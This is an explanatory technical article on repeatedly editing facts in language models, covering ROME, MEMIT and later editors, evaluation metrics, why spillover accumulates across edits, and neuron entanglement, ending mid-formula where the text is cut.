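# Editing facts in language models repeatedly: spillover, entangled neurons and sparse autoencoders

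## What does it mean to edit facts in a language model again and again?

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model answers about a particular fact without retraining it. A language model picks up most of its facts during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Those facts are stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. Some go out of date, and others were wrong to begin with. An editor is an algorithm that takes a model and a new fact and returns a model that gives the new answer, ideally with nothing else changed.

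Editing research usually treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, write an edit as (s, r, o → o*), where o is the object the model gives now and o* is the object it should give. Take a question from ZsRE, a standard test set: "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" The subject is Watts Humphrey, an American software engineer, the relation is "attended university", and the new object is the University of Michigan. (Humphrey actually studied at the University of Chicago and the Illinois Institute of Technology. False targets are common in these tests, and they have an advantage: a model that gives one probably got it from the edit.)

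A single edit of this kind is fairly easy. Lifelong editing, also called sequential editing, is harder because it means applying many edits to one model without resetting it in between. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested ROME, a well-known editor from 2022, on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2-7B. After one edit, the model gave the new answer 85% of the time. After 1,000 edits in a row, it did so only 1% of the time, and almost all of its answers to unrelated questions had changed.

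### Why edit at all?

The obvious alternative is to retrain the model on newer text, but Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) call frequent retraining prohibitively expensive in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. Llama 3, for example, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and facts change much faster than anyone can repeat training on that scale. Thede and colleagues compared snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and extracted 506,035 question-answer pairs about new or changed facts, with more than 100,000 changes in a month.

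Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new facts alone, takes far less compute. But it spreads each update over many weights and can disturb unrelated knowledge. Constrained versions that limit this disturbance tend to learn the exact wording of the training question and fail on paraphrases. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same trade-off in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With side effects held about equal, targeted editing carried over to paraphrases much better than constrained fine-tuning. Each targeted edit took about 4.5 seconds on one model and 8.7 on another, using a single GPU.

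The more serious competitor is to leave the model alone and put the fact in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds relevant passages in an external store and adds them to the model's input. Updating a fact then means updating a text file. The costs come later, with every question:

- The answer depends on the search finding the right passage, and *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) also lists limits on prompt length, slower responses and a more complicated system.
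- Longer prompts are disproportionately expensive, because the cost of a transformer's attention grows with the square of the input length, as *SR-KI* (2025) points out.
- Irrelevant or conflicting facts in the prompt can spread errors to other answers, according to *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025).

Even so, retrieval does well. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared a simple retrieval baseline with a range of editors. On an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model given a sequence of ZsRE facts, retrieval produced the new answer for 90% of the edited questions and 90% of their paraphrases. AlphaEdit, the strongest weight editor in that test, did so for 46% and 35%. Thede and colleagues also found that retrieval can beat editing on their much larger set of real changes.

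The argument for editing therefore rests less on accuracy than on how long each query takes. Ren and colleagues timed both approaches and found that storing a fact as text was quicker than rewriting weights, but it slowed down every later answer, which rewriting did not. No method they tested was fast at both adding facts and answering queries.

### Where a model keeps a fact

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token of its input. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a score for each possible next token. The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between tokens, so the vector at "Humphrey" can carry information about "Watts". MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers) process each token's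 vector separately and hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

An MLP layer works in two steps. With h_pre for the residual stream before the layer and h_post for the stream after it:

a = σ(W_enc · h_pre)

v = W_dec · a = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

h_post = h_pre + v

The first matrix, W_enc, turns the incoming vector into a longer one, typically four times as long, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of a is the activation of one hidden unit, or neuron. Each neuron j has its own column v_j in the second matrix, W_dec. The layer's output is the sum of these columns, each weighted by its neuron's activation.

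An MLP can be read as a store of keys and values. A pattern in the input activates a neuron, and the neuron writes a vector that shifts the prediction. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to passages ending in "substitutes", another to mentions of military bases, and another to television shows. Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to surface wording, and those in the upper layers mostly to topics.

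The evidence is weaker for the values. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's output vector favored most matched the actual next token of its top passage up to 3.5% of the time, which is rare but thousands of times better than chance. A single neuron also doesn't usually determine the answer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it. "Store" is still a useful description, as long as it isn't taken to mean that a fact such as Watts Humphrey's university has its own slot.

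In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) distinguish this per-neuron reading from a per-layer one, in which the key is the whole activation vector a and the value is the vector v that W_dec returns for it. Editors such as ROME use the per-layer reading. To change Humphrey's university, they find the activation vector that the question produces and change W_dec so that the same key returns a value leading to "University of Michigan". If the change to W_dec is a matrix Δ, the layer's output changes by Δ · a, which, as Liu and colleagues note, amounts to adding a vector to the residual stream.

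An edited model may produce the new answer differently from how it produced the old one. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, give Elon Musk's birthplace as Germany instead of South Africa. Before the edit, the first hint of South Africa appeared among the model's ten most likely tokens at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24.

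### What should hold after many edits?

Call the original model f₀ and the model after T edits f_T. The editor builds each model from the one before it, so f_T comes from f_(T−1) and the T-th fact. The goal, as both the WISE paper and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MicroEdit*, define it, is:

f_T(x) = the new answer, if x asks about an edited fact

f_T(x) = f₀(x), for every other x

The second line compares f_T with the model before any edit, so small losses at each step add up. The first line covers all the edits so far, so the first edit still has to hold after the thousandth. Paraphrases surely count as asking about an edited fact, but it is less clear which other questions do. If the model is edited to say that Watts Humphrey went to the University of Michigan, its answer to "In which state did Watts Humphrey go to university?" should probably change too. Ren and colleagues score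 such consequences separately, as portability, and many studies leave them out.

Three metrics are standard. For edit t, let x_t be the edited question, x′_t a paraphrase, y_t the new answer and u_t an unrelated question. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

Reliability = (1/T) Σ 1[f_T(x_t) = y_t]

Generalization = (1/T) Σ 1[f_T(x′_t) = y_t]

Locality = (1/T) Σ 1[f_T(u_t) = f₀(u_t)]

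Suppose someone makes three edits in a row and then tests the model. The first edit uses the Humphrey question. The second uses a ZsRE record that *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) prints in full. The third comes from the MicroEdit case study, but its paraphrase is invented. The model's answers are hypothetical.

| Edit and new answer | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated question, before and after |
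|---|---|---|---|
| What university did Watts Humphrey attend? University of Michigan | University of Michigan (1) | "…take part in?" University of Chicago (0) | Who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge*? Hugo Weaving, Hugo Weaving (1) |
| What company built USS Leedstown? Bethlehem Steel | Newport News (0) | "What company manufactures…?" Newport News (0) | How old is the actress who plays Phyllis on *Y&R*? 38, 38 (1) |
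| What language is Garowe Principles written in? Dutch | Dutch (1) | "In which language…?" Dutch (1) | When did the Wave Hill walk-off end? 1975, 1966 (0) |

Reliability is 2/3 because the third edit undid the second. Generalization is 1/3 because the model learned the Humphrey answer only for the original wording. Locality is 2/3. The age in the second row counts as preserved, even though the dataset's answer is 44, because the model gives the same wrong answer as before the edits. If locality required the correct answer, it would be 1/3.

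Papers do not always make clear which definition of locality their scores use. Ren and colleagues define locality as agreement with the original model, but they report a locality of 15.5% for an unedited model, which would score 100% under that definition.

Average scores also need care, because papers calculate them differently. The WISE and MicroEdit papers take the ordinary mean of the three scores, here 0.56. Liu and colleagues take the harmonic mean, here 0.50, which a single low score reduces much more. In their tests, GRACE, an editor that stores its edits outside the weights, scored 100 on reliability, 99.8 on locality and 0.37 on generalization after 1,000 edits. The ordinary mean of those scores is about 67, and the harmonic mean is 1.1.

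All three metrics measure a model's answers to particular questions, so a model could score well on them and still get worse at arithmetic. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) lists general ability as a fourth criterion. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

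### The test sets

Four datasets supply most of the edits in this literature.

ZsRE consists of short factual questions, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated question. Its test split has 19,086 examples, and a typical experiment uses about 1,000 of them.

The edits in CounterFact are false statements. Its locality prompts are harder than ZsRE's because they keep the relation but replace the subject with a similar one. For example, after an edit to one person's native language, the model is tested on someone else's.

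WikiFactDiff uses real changes, found by comparing the January 2021 and February 2023 versions of Wikidata. It includes new entities and obsolete facts as well as replacements.

SelfCheckGPT contains encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with a correction based on Wikipedia for each false sentence. The targets are whole sentences, so exact matching makes little sense. The WISE and MicroEdit papers and *LOKI* (2026) instead report perplexity on the corrected text, which is lower, and better, when the model assigns that text a higher probability. They give no generalization score for this dataset.

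These tests are small compared with the 100,000 changes a month that Thede and colleagues counted. The models are also small, mostly open ones with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

### Rewriting weights or adding a module

Editors differ most basically in whether they touch the original weights.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and so do locate-then-edit methods, which find the layers that recall a fact and rewrite their MLP weights with a closed-form update. ROME, its successor MEMIT, and AlphaEdit all work this way. MEND also changes the weights, but it first trains a second network to compute the change. None of these methods alters the model's size or speed.

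The other group freezes the original weights and puts a module beside them. GRACE stores a list of activations and their replacements. WISE copies one MLP matrix into a side memory and edits only the copy. MicroEdit also belongs in this group, although its paper describes it as neuron-level editing within the model. It attaches a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and trains only that network's output weights. SCAN does something similar with a related kind of network.

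Researchers disagree about which editing methods count as modifying a model's parameters. Ren and colleagues include WISE because it stores facts in trained weights, while the MicroEdit paper lists it as parameter-preserving. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) groups MEND with methods that add a memory. For lifelong editing, the more useful test is whether the original weights stay frozen, because that determines whether the original model is still available.

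An added module needs a switch that tests whether an input should take the edited path or the original one. When the switch sends an unrelated question down the original path, the answer stays the same no matter how many edits the module holds. When it sends a paraphrase of an edited question down the same path, the edit has no effect, which is how GRACE can score so well on locality and so badly on generalization.

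The standard version of WISE also adds about 3% to response time and 4% to GPU memory, and a version with several side memories adds about 7% to response time after 3,000 edits. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* objects that such modules keep accumulating knowledge without removing stale entries.

After the Humphrey edit, the layer multiplies every input by the altered matrix, so its output shifts by Δ · a even when the question has nothing to do with Watts Humphrey.

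## Why does changing one fact disturb others, and why does the damage grow?

How far an unrelated answer shifts depends on how the editor chooses Δ. ROME is a good place to start because its Δ has a short formula and later editors such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit build on it.

### How ROME writes one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT2-XL recalls a fact. They gave the model 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the tokens that name the subject, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. They then reran the noisy prompts, each time restoring one internal vector to its clean value. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points. At that token, the MLP layers contributed up to 6.6 points and the attention layers up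 to 1.6. ROME therefore edits one MLP layer in the middle of the model, using the activations at the last subject token, which for Watts Humphrey is the end of "Humphrey".

The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key k\*. ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averages the activation vectors at the last subject token.
2. Find the value v\*. With all weights frozen, gradient descent searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "University of Michigan". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Watts Humphrey is a", so that he remains the same sort of thing.
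3. Change W_dec so that k\* returns v\*.

The third step is the one that affects other facts. Write W for W_dec, let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles, and let the columns of V be their values. Meng and colleagues assume that pretraining left W as the best least-squares fit, which means that

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as closely as possible and the new pair exactly:

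minimize ‖ŴK − V‖², subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

A Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, turns this into

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Subtract the first equation from this one, and write C for KKᵀ and Δ for Ŵ − W:

Δ C = Λ k\*ᵀ, so Δ = Λ uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k\*

The constraint fixes Λ. The output for k\* has to change by the residual r = v\* − Wk\*, so Λ(uᵀk\*) = r, and

Δ = r uᵀ / (uᵀk\*)

The denominator is the dot product of u and k\*, a single number. Every column of Δ is a multiple of r, so Δ has rank one, which is why the method's full name is Rank-One Model Editing.

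### What happens to every other key

Multiplying Δ by any other key k gives the shift in that key's output:

Δk = r · (uᵀk) / (uᵀk\*)

We call this fraction the overlap between k and the edited key. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that the edit does not affect. An unrelated question with an overlap of 0.1 gets a tenth of the "University of Michigan" residual added to its output. The shift is always in the direction of r, and only its size varies.

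The matrix C determines which keys get the most protection. Nobody has the true K, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that this has taken about 44 million tokens per edited layer, and 36 hours on a single GPU for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They found that about 32,000 tokens worked nearly as well on that model, at least for single edits and batches, but they did not test long sequences of edits.

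So C summarizes the layer's inputs over ordinary text and doesn't list facts to preserve. ROME minimizes the total squared change in the layer's outputs over that text, and disturbing a rarely mentioned fact adds little to that total.

A layer with only two neurons is enough to see the consequences. Let the edited key be (1, 0), which activates only the first neuron. Suppose the layer also handles a common old key, (0.6, 0.8), and a rare one, (0, 1). If C were the identity matrix, u would equal k\*, and the common key would shift by 0.6r. Now suppose the sample text contains the common key nine times and one key along each axis. Then

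C = [4.24, 4.32; 4.32, 6.76] and u = (0.676, −0.432)

| Key | Overlap if C is the identity | Overlap with C from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Edited key (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Common old key (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Rare old key (0, 1) | 0 | −0.64 |

C reduces the sum of squared overlaps over all eleven sample keys from 4.24 to 1.48, as intended. But the rare key, which shares no neuron with the edited fact, now shifts by almost two-thirds of a residual.

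The second column of Δ is −0.64r, although the edited fact doesn't activate the second neuron. This is edit overshooting, where an update meant for one fact changes parameters that the fact doesn't need. Here the change to the second neuron is also useful, because it protects the common key.

Real layers have more room to keep keys from overlapping, since each key has 6,400 entries in GPT2-XL and 16,384 in GPT-J, according to Gupta and colleagues. But if a layer handles more keys than it has neurons, some keys must still overlap.

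### Spreading an edit over several layers

ROME adds one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, adds thousands in one update. As *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains, thousands of exact constraints would probably conflict or badly damage the model. MEMIT therefore treats new facts as further terms in the least-squares fit. With the new keys in a matrix K₁ and their residuals in R, the update is

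Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000. With a larger weight, the edit preserves old outputs better but fits new facts less exactly. For a single fact, the formula reduces to r uᵀ/(1 + uᵀk\*), with u = C₀⁻¹k\*. This is ROME's update with a slightly larger denominator, so the outputs for other keys shift in the same way as before.

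MEMIT also divides the work among several layers, on the grounds that smaller weight changes make an edit more robust. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector z that the residual stream should hold after layer 8, and then works upward from layer 3. At layer l the update aims to add

r_l = (z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

where h is the vector the model currently has after layer 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, which gives six roughly equal shares.

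Spreading an edit across six layers may not reduce its effect on an unrelated question. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* notes that a fact's residual points the same way in every edited layer. The question's total shift is therefore roughly the full residual times the average of the question's overlaps in the six layers. Overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel, but if the overlaps are all similar, spreading the edit does not reduce the shift.

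Later layers can also enlarge a small change. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), ROME amplifies the signal 35-fold at the one layer it edits in GPT2-XL. MEMIT makes smaller changes at each layer it edits. In the same study, MEMIT edits to layers 4 to 8 of a model hardly changed those layers' direct contributions to the answer. Most of the effect appeared in attention layers 17 to 22, much as it did with ROME.

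MEMIT works well when it can add all the facts at once. Meng and colleagues put 10,000 ZsRE facts into GPT-J in one update, and the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, against 27.0% before. When they added the same facts one by one with ROME, the model gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9%. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that repeated editing causes much of the damage.

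### From one edit to a thousand

After T edits, the output for an old key has shifted by the sum of all the separate shifts:

o₁r₁ + o₂r₂ + … + o_T r_T

where rᵢ is the residual of edit i and oᵢ is its overlap with the old key. Suppose there are 1,000 edits, all residuals have the same length, and each overlap is either 0.02 or −0.02, as if by the toss of a coin. On average the cross terms cancel and the squared lengths add up, so the typical total is

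0.02 × √1000 ≈ 0.63

of one residual. No single edit shifted the old key by more than 2% of what it takes to install a new answer, but together they shifted it by 63%.

Treating the overlaps like coin tosses is optimistic. If they all had the same sign and all the residuals pointed the same way, the total would be 20 residuals, and the old key would shift by a full residual after 50 edits instead of 2,500.

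The calculation simplifies in other ways too. The overlap of 0.02 is illustrative, and real overlaps vary. Edits are rarely independent. In CounterFact, for example, many edits change a person's native language, so both their keys and their new answers resemble one another. Each edit also alters the model from which the editor calculates the next residual. Whether a shift of 0.63 changes an answer depends on its direction and on how close the second most likely answer was.

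### Do existing edits overshoot?

Wang and colleagues introduced the term "edit overshooting" in the MicroEdit paper and supported the idea with three measurements of how models use their neurons. They first counted the active neurons in each layer and found that activations above 0.1 were rare in the lower and middle layers and most common near the output.

Next they masked the less active neurons and compared the model's top token and five most likely tokens with the original ones. Keeping the 60% most active neurons preserved the output. After comparing this with keeping a random selection, or only the neurons below the threshold, they concluded that only the highly active neurons are essential. They argue that updating the weights attached to those neurons is enough, and that existing editors overshoot because they update more.

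The measurements mainly support the first of the claim's two parts, that weakly active neurons matter little to the answer at hand. This is expected, since those neurons add little to the layer's output. But 60% of the neurons is not a small set. In a layer of GPT2-XL's size, it would be 3,840 neurons. In the older model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical input activated at most about half of a layer's neurons, so keeping the top 60% would usually have removed no active neurons.

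The measurements here don't test the second part, that existing editors do harm by changing the other neurons' weights, because they don't involve an actual edit. A direct test would undo the columns of a real edit's Δ that belong to weakly active neurons, then check whether the new answer survives and the side effects shrink. ROME very likely changes the weights of some inactive neurons, since multiplying by C⁻¹ usually gives u nonzero entries where k\* has zeros. It is less clear whether undoing those changes would help. In the two-neuron example, undoing the change to the inactive neuron would spare the rare key but raise the common key's overlap from 0.09 back to 0.60.

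### What makes the shifts add up?

The sum o₁r₁ + … + o_T r_T can become large because the residuals are long, the residuals point in similar directions, or the overlaps are large. Researchers have found evidence for each cause.

Overfitting probably causes long residuals. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) compared how confidently a model states edited facts and facts it learned in pretraining. Llama-3-8B gave facts from pretraining an average probability of 49%. It gave edited facts 77% after MEMIT and 99% after EMMET, a version of ROME that edits facts in batches.

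Their remedy is to stop the search for v\* as soon as the new answer is the most probable token in every context used in the search. After 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit, in batches of 100, this raised the harmonic mean of the three editing scores from 61.9 to 72.8. It also cut the time per edit by 63%. They measured probabilities rather than the length of r, but a search that stops earlier should usually end closer to where it began.

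Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined the other two factors in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*. They write each update as Δᵢ = αᵢβᵢᵀ, where αᵢ is the residual and kᵀβᵢ says how strongly a key k triggers it. For an edited fact e with key k_e, they define superimposed noise as the squared shift from all the edits minus the squared shift from its own:

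noise_e = ‖Σᵢ Δᵢk_e‖² − ‖Δ_e k_e‖²

This expands into a sum of terms of the form (k_eᵀβᵢ)(αᵢᵀαⱼ)(βⱼᵀk_e). The first and last factors measure wrong activation, where one fact's key triggers another fact's edit. The middle factor measures how much two edits push the output in the same direction. In the coin-toss example, the noise would be about 0.4, the square of 0.63.

On GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B, editing success fell slowly as this noise rose, then sharply once the noise passed a threshold, so a gradual build-up can look like a sudden collapse. AlphaEdit, which adds a projection that steers updates away from existing keys, had much less wrong activation than MEMIT but still declined.

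Cao and colleagues therefore built DeltaEdit, which uses AlphaEdit's β but makes each new residual perpendicular to earlier ones when the noise is high. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the new answer was the model's top choice for 93.9% of edited prompts, compared with 77.1% for AlphaEdit. On ZsRE, the two methods were almost equal (94.9% and 94.5%). Cao and colleagues attribute this to ZsRE's more varied answers, which leave fewer residuals pointing the same way. DeltaEdit protects at most three-quarters of the output dimensions, so in GPT2-XL, which has 1,600, it can protect at most 1,200 directions for 3,000 edits.

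The overlaps themselves can grow out of a simple omission. If an editor keeps using the C it computed at the start, nothing in C represents the facts it has added since, and each new update is free to disturb them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, add the key of every earlier edit to the matrix:

Δ_t = R_t K_tᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + … + K_tK_tᵀ)⁻¹

They prove that the updates then add up to exactly a single joint update for all the facts, provided the target values stay the same. In practice, editors recompute the targets after each step, which causes small differences.

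Including the earlier keys made a large difference in their experiments. PRUNE, a variant of MEMIT that limits the size of updates, succeeded on 99.9% of edited CounterFact prompts with the earlier keys and on 56.3% without them. Its score on neighboring facts was 79.9 with them and 48.2 without. Plain MEMIT with the earlier keys also preserved the model's general ability through 2,000 edits. From these results the paper concludes that stability is guaranteed as long as the sequence matches a joint update, which seems too strong. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports longer tests in which general ability collapsed completely after 8,000 edits with AlphaEdit, which already includes the earlier keys.

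### What does the accumulated change do to the model?

In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their overall size, increased with every update. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the norm had about doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT.

Larger matrices produce larger outputs, which make up more of the residual stream. On Wikipedia text, layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the combined norm of all the layers' outputs before editing, 7% after editing with AlphaEdit, and almost 40% after editing with MEMIT. MEMIT's five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking," meaning that the edits succeed partly because the edited layers outweigh the rest of the model, whose contributions other tasks still depend on.

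Their editor, ENCORE, combines early stopping with a penalty on the distance between the edited matrix and the original. The penalty adds a multiple of the identity matrix inside MEMIT's inverse:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (λ_p K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λ_n I)⁻¹

K₀ contains the keys to preserve, and λ_p and λ_n set the strength of the two kinds of protection. After 10,000 edits, ENCORE's performance on six language benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. Each edit took 3.35 seconds on Llama-3-8B, 61% less time than with MEMIT. Most of the gain in editing scores came from the penalty. MEMIT's combined score rose from 50.1 to 57.2 with early stopping alone, 71.9 with the penalty alone, and 73.7 with both. But the same penalty helped much less when Gupta and colleagues added it to EMMET and AlphaEdit, so size is probably not the only problem.

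Zhang and colleagues look at direction instead. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction qᵢ and writes one output direction pᵢ, with a strength σᵢ called a singular value. They rebuilt the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B from only the strongest parts, up to 5% of the sum of all singular values. The model kept 62.6% of its performance on four tasks from GLUE, a set of language tests. (These tasks have only two or three possible answers, so guessing already earns a fair share of that.)

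They then added random noise of the same size to different groups of input directions. Performance dropped sharply when the noise was in the strongest groups and barely changed when it was in the weakest. This is the best evidence that growth alone cannot explain collapse.

To see whether edits cause such damage, Zhang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds. Editing success and GLUE scores held up until about round 10 and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. The strongest directions gradually rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their original positions. However, the similarity between the old and new dominant parts as a whole dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. The timing is consistent with a link between these changes and the loss of performance, but it doesn't establish which causes the other.

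Stronger support comes from an intervention called REVIVE, an add-on for existing editors that removes any part of an update that reads from or writes to the strongest directions of the original weight matrix. Models edited with it kept an average of 86% of their GLUE performance after 10,000 edits.

The next table compares ENCORE and REVIVE on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Each score is the percentage of cases where the intended answer is more probable than its rival, so a broken model scores about 50.

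| Model | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, in Zhang and colleagues | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT, in Gupta and colleagues | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |
| MEMIT, in Zhang and colleagues | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |

Both remedies restore the edits but fall far short of restoring the neighboring facts, whose scores remain nearer to chance than to the unedited model's 89.7. Benchmark results can evidently stay stable despite a lot of damage to individual facts.

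### Are these different explanations?

The explanations for the growing damage conflict only in part. All of them attribute it to the accumulated sum of updates rather than any one bad edit, and several describe the same change in different terms. In GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one matrix from 105.5 to 20,947. An accumulated change about 200 times the size of the original matrix is bound to replace its strongest directions as well. REVIVE, which protects those directions, also held the norm to 163.5. Because a remedy usually changes several quantities at once, its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

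The papers differ over what an editor should control. Gupta and colleagues limit the size of the change, Cao and colleagues limit the similarity of the residuals, and Zhang and colleagues limit the directions that an update may affect. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* argues that such limits are mostly unnecessary if the editor keeps track of earlier edits. Tracking edits is the simplest remedy and probably the first to try, but the paper's tests stop at 2,000 edits, far fewer than AlphaEdit had received when it collapsed in longer tests.

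All four explanations depend on the size and direction of the change and on overlap between keys. None depends on how many parameters an edit touches, which is what "overshooting" refers to. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces the overlap between keys to the way models represent facts. Edits would not interfere with each other if those representations did not overlap, but the representations did overlap in the many models the paper examined.

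## Why is a single fact hard to isolate in a model's neurons?

Knowledge entanglement means that unrelated facts use the same neurons, so an edit that changes only the weights one fact needs can still alter others. If some of the neurons that produce the name of Watts Humphrey's university also help produce the name of USS Leedstown's builder, changing only those neurons can alter both answers. More precise editing wouldn't fix this, though it would fix overshooting, where an editor changes weights that the edited fact doesn't need.

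A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. The most common explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this when each concept is rarely active, although the concepts then interfere somewhat with one another. The paper also says that neurons in large language models seem rarely to match a single clean concept.

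### Three concepts in two dimensions

Take a layer with two neurons that has to represent three concepts. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them. The dot product of the activation vector with a concept's direction measures how strongly that concept is present.

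| What the layer represents | Readout of concept 1 | Readout of concept 2 | Readout of concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 alone | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Concept 2 alone | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Concepts 1 and 2 together | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Writing concept 1 lowers the readouts of the other two by 0.5. If the model treats negative readouts as zero, a single concept can still be read without interference, but two concepts present at once halve each other's readouts. The arrangement therefore suits concepts that seldom occur together. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare concepts as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

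Now let the three directions be the keys of three facts, and suppose an editor adds Δ to the output matrix so that the output for d₁ shifts by r. The three directions sum to zero, so

Δd₁ + Δd₂ + Δd₃ = 0

The shifts for the other two facts must then add up to −r. The editor can divide that amount between them or put it all on one, but no Δ leaves both unchanged. ROME's matrix C doesn't prevent this. If ordinary text contains the three keys equally often, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, and ROME shifts each of the other facts by −0.5r.

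Shared neurons don't always cause this problem. If the layer had only two concepts, at (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), both neurons would respond to both concepts. But the directions are perpendicular, so an editor could change one fact without changing the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly notes that finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition. Some neurons may also be less polysemantic than they look. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalizing across related patterns.

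### Do unrelated facts share neurons?

The MicroEdit paper's evidence for entanglement comes from ten randomly selected statements. Wang and colleagues compared how similar the statements were in meaning with how similar their neuron activations were, first averaging the activations over all tokens and then using only the last token. Even unrelated statements shared up to 18% of their activated neurons. One example pairs a statement that bananas contain a lot of potassium with one that the Sun revolves around the Earth in geocentric models.

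The sample is small, since ten statements make only 45 pairs, and 18% is the maximum overlap rather than the average. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap chance would produce. If every statement activated a random 18% of a layer's neurons, any two statements would share about 18% of their active neurons. Such activation rates were normal in the older model that Geva and colleagues studied, so the overlap could be no more than chance. In a layer where each statement activates only 2% of the neurons, an 18% overlap would be far above chance.

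The measurement also doesn't involve an edit, so shared activation shows only that editing the banana fact might interfere with the astronomical one. Testing this would require making the edit and checking whether facts that share more neurons with the banana fact change more often.

### How much do the keys of different facts overlap?

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between two facts' keys, which bears directly on ROME's side effects. They rewrite it as

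overlap = (C^(−1/2)k\*) · (C^(−1/2)k) / ‖C^(−1/2)k\*‖²

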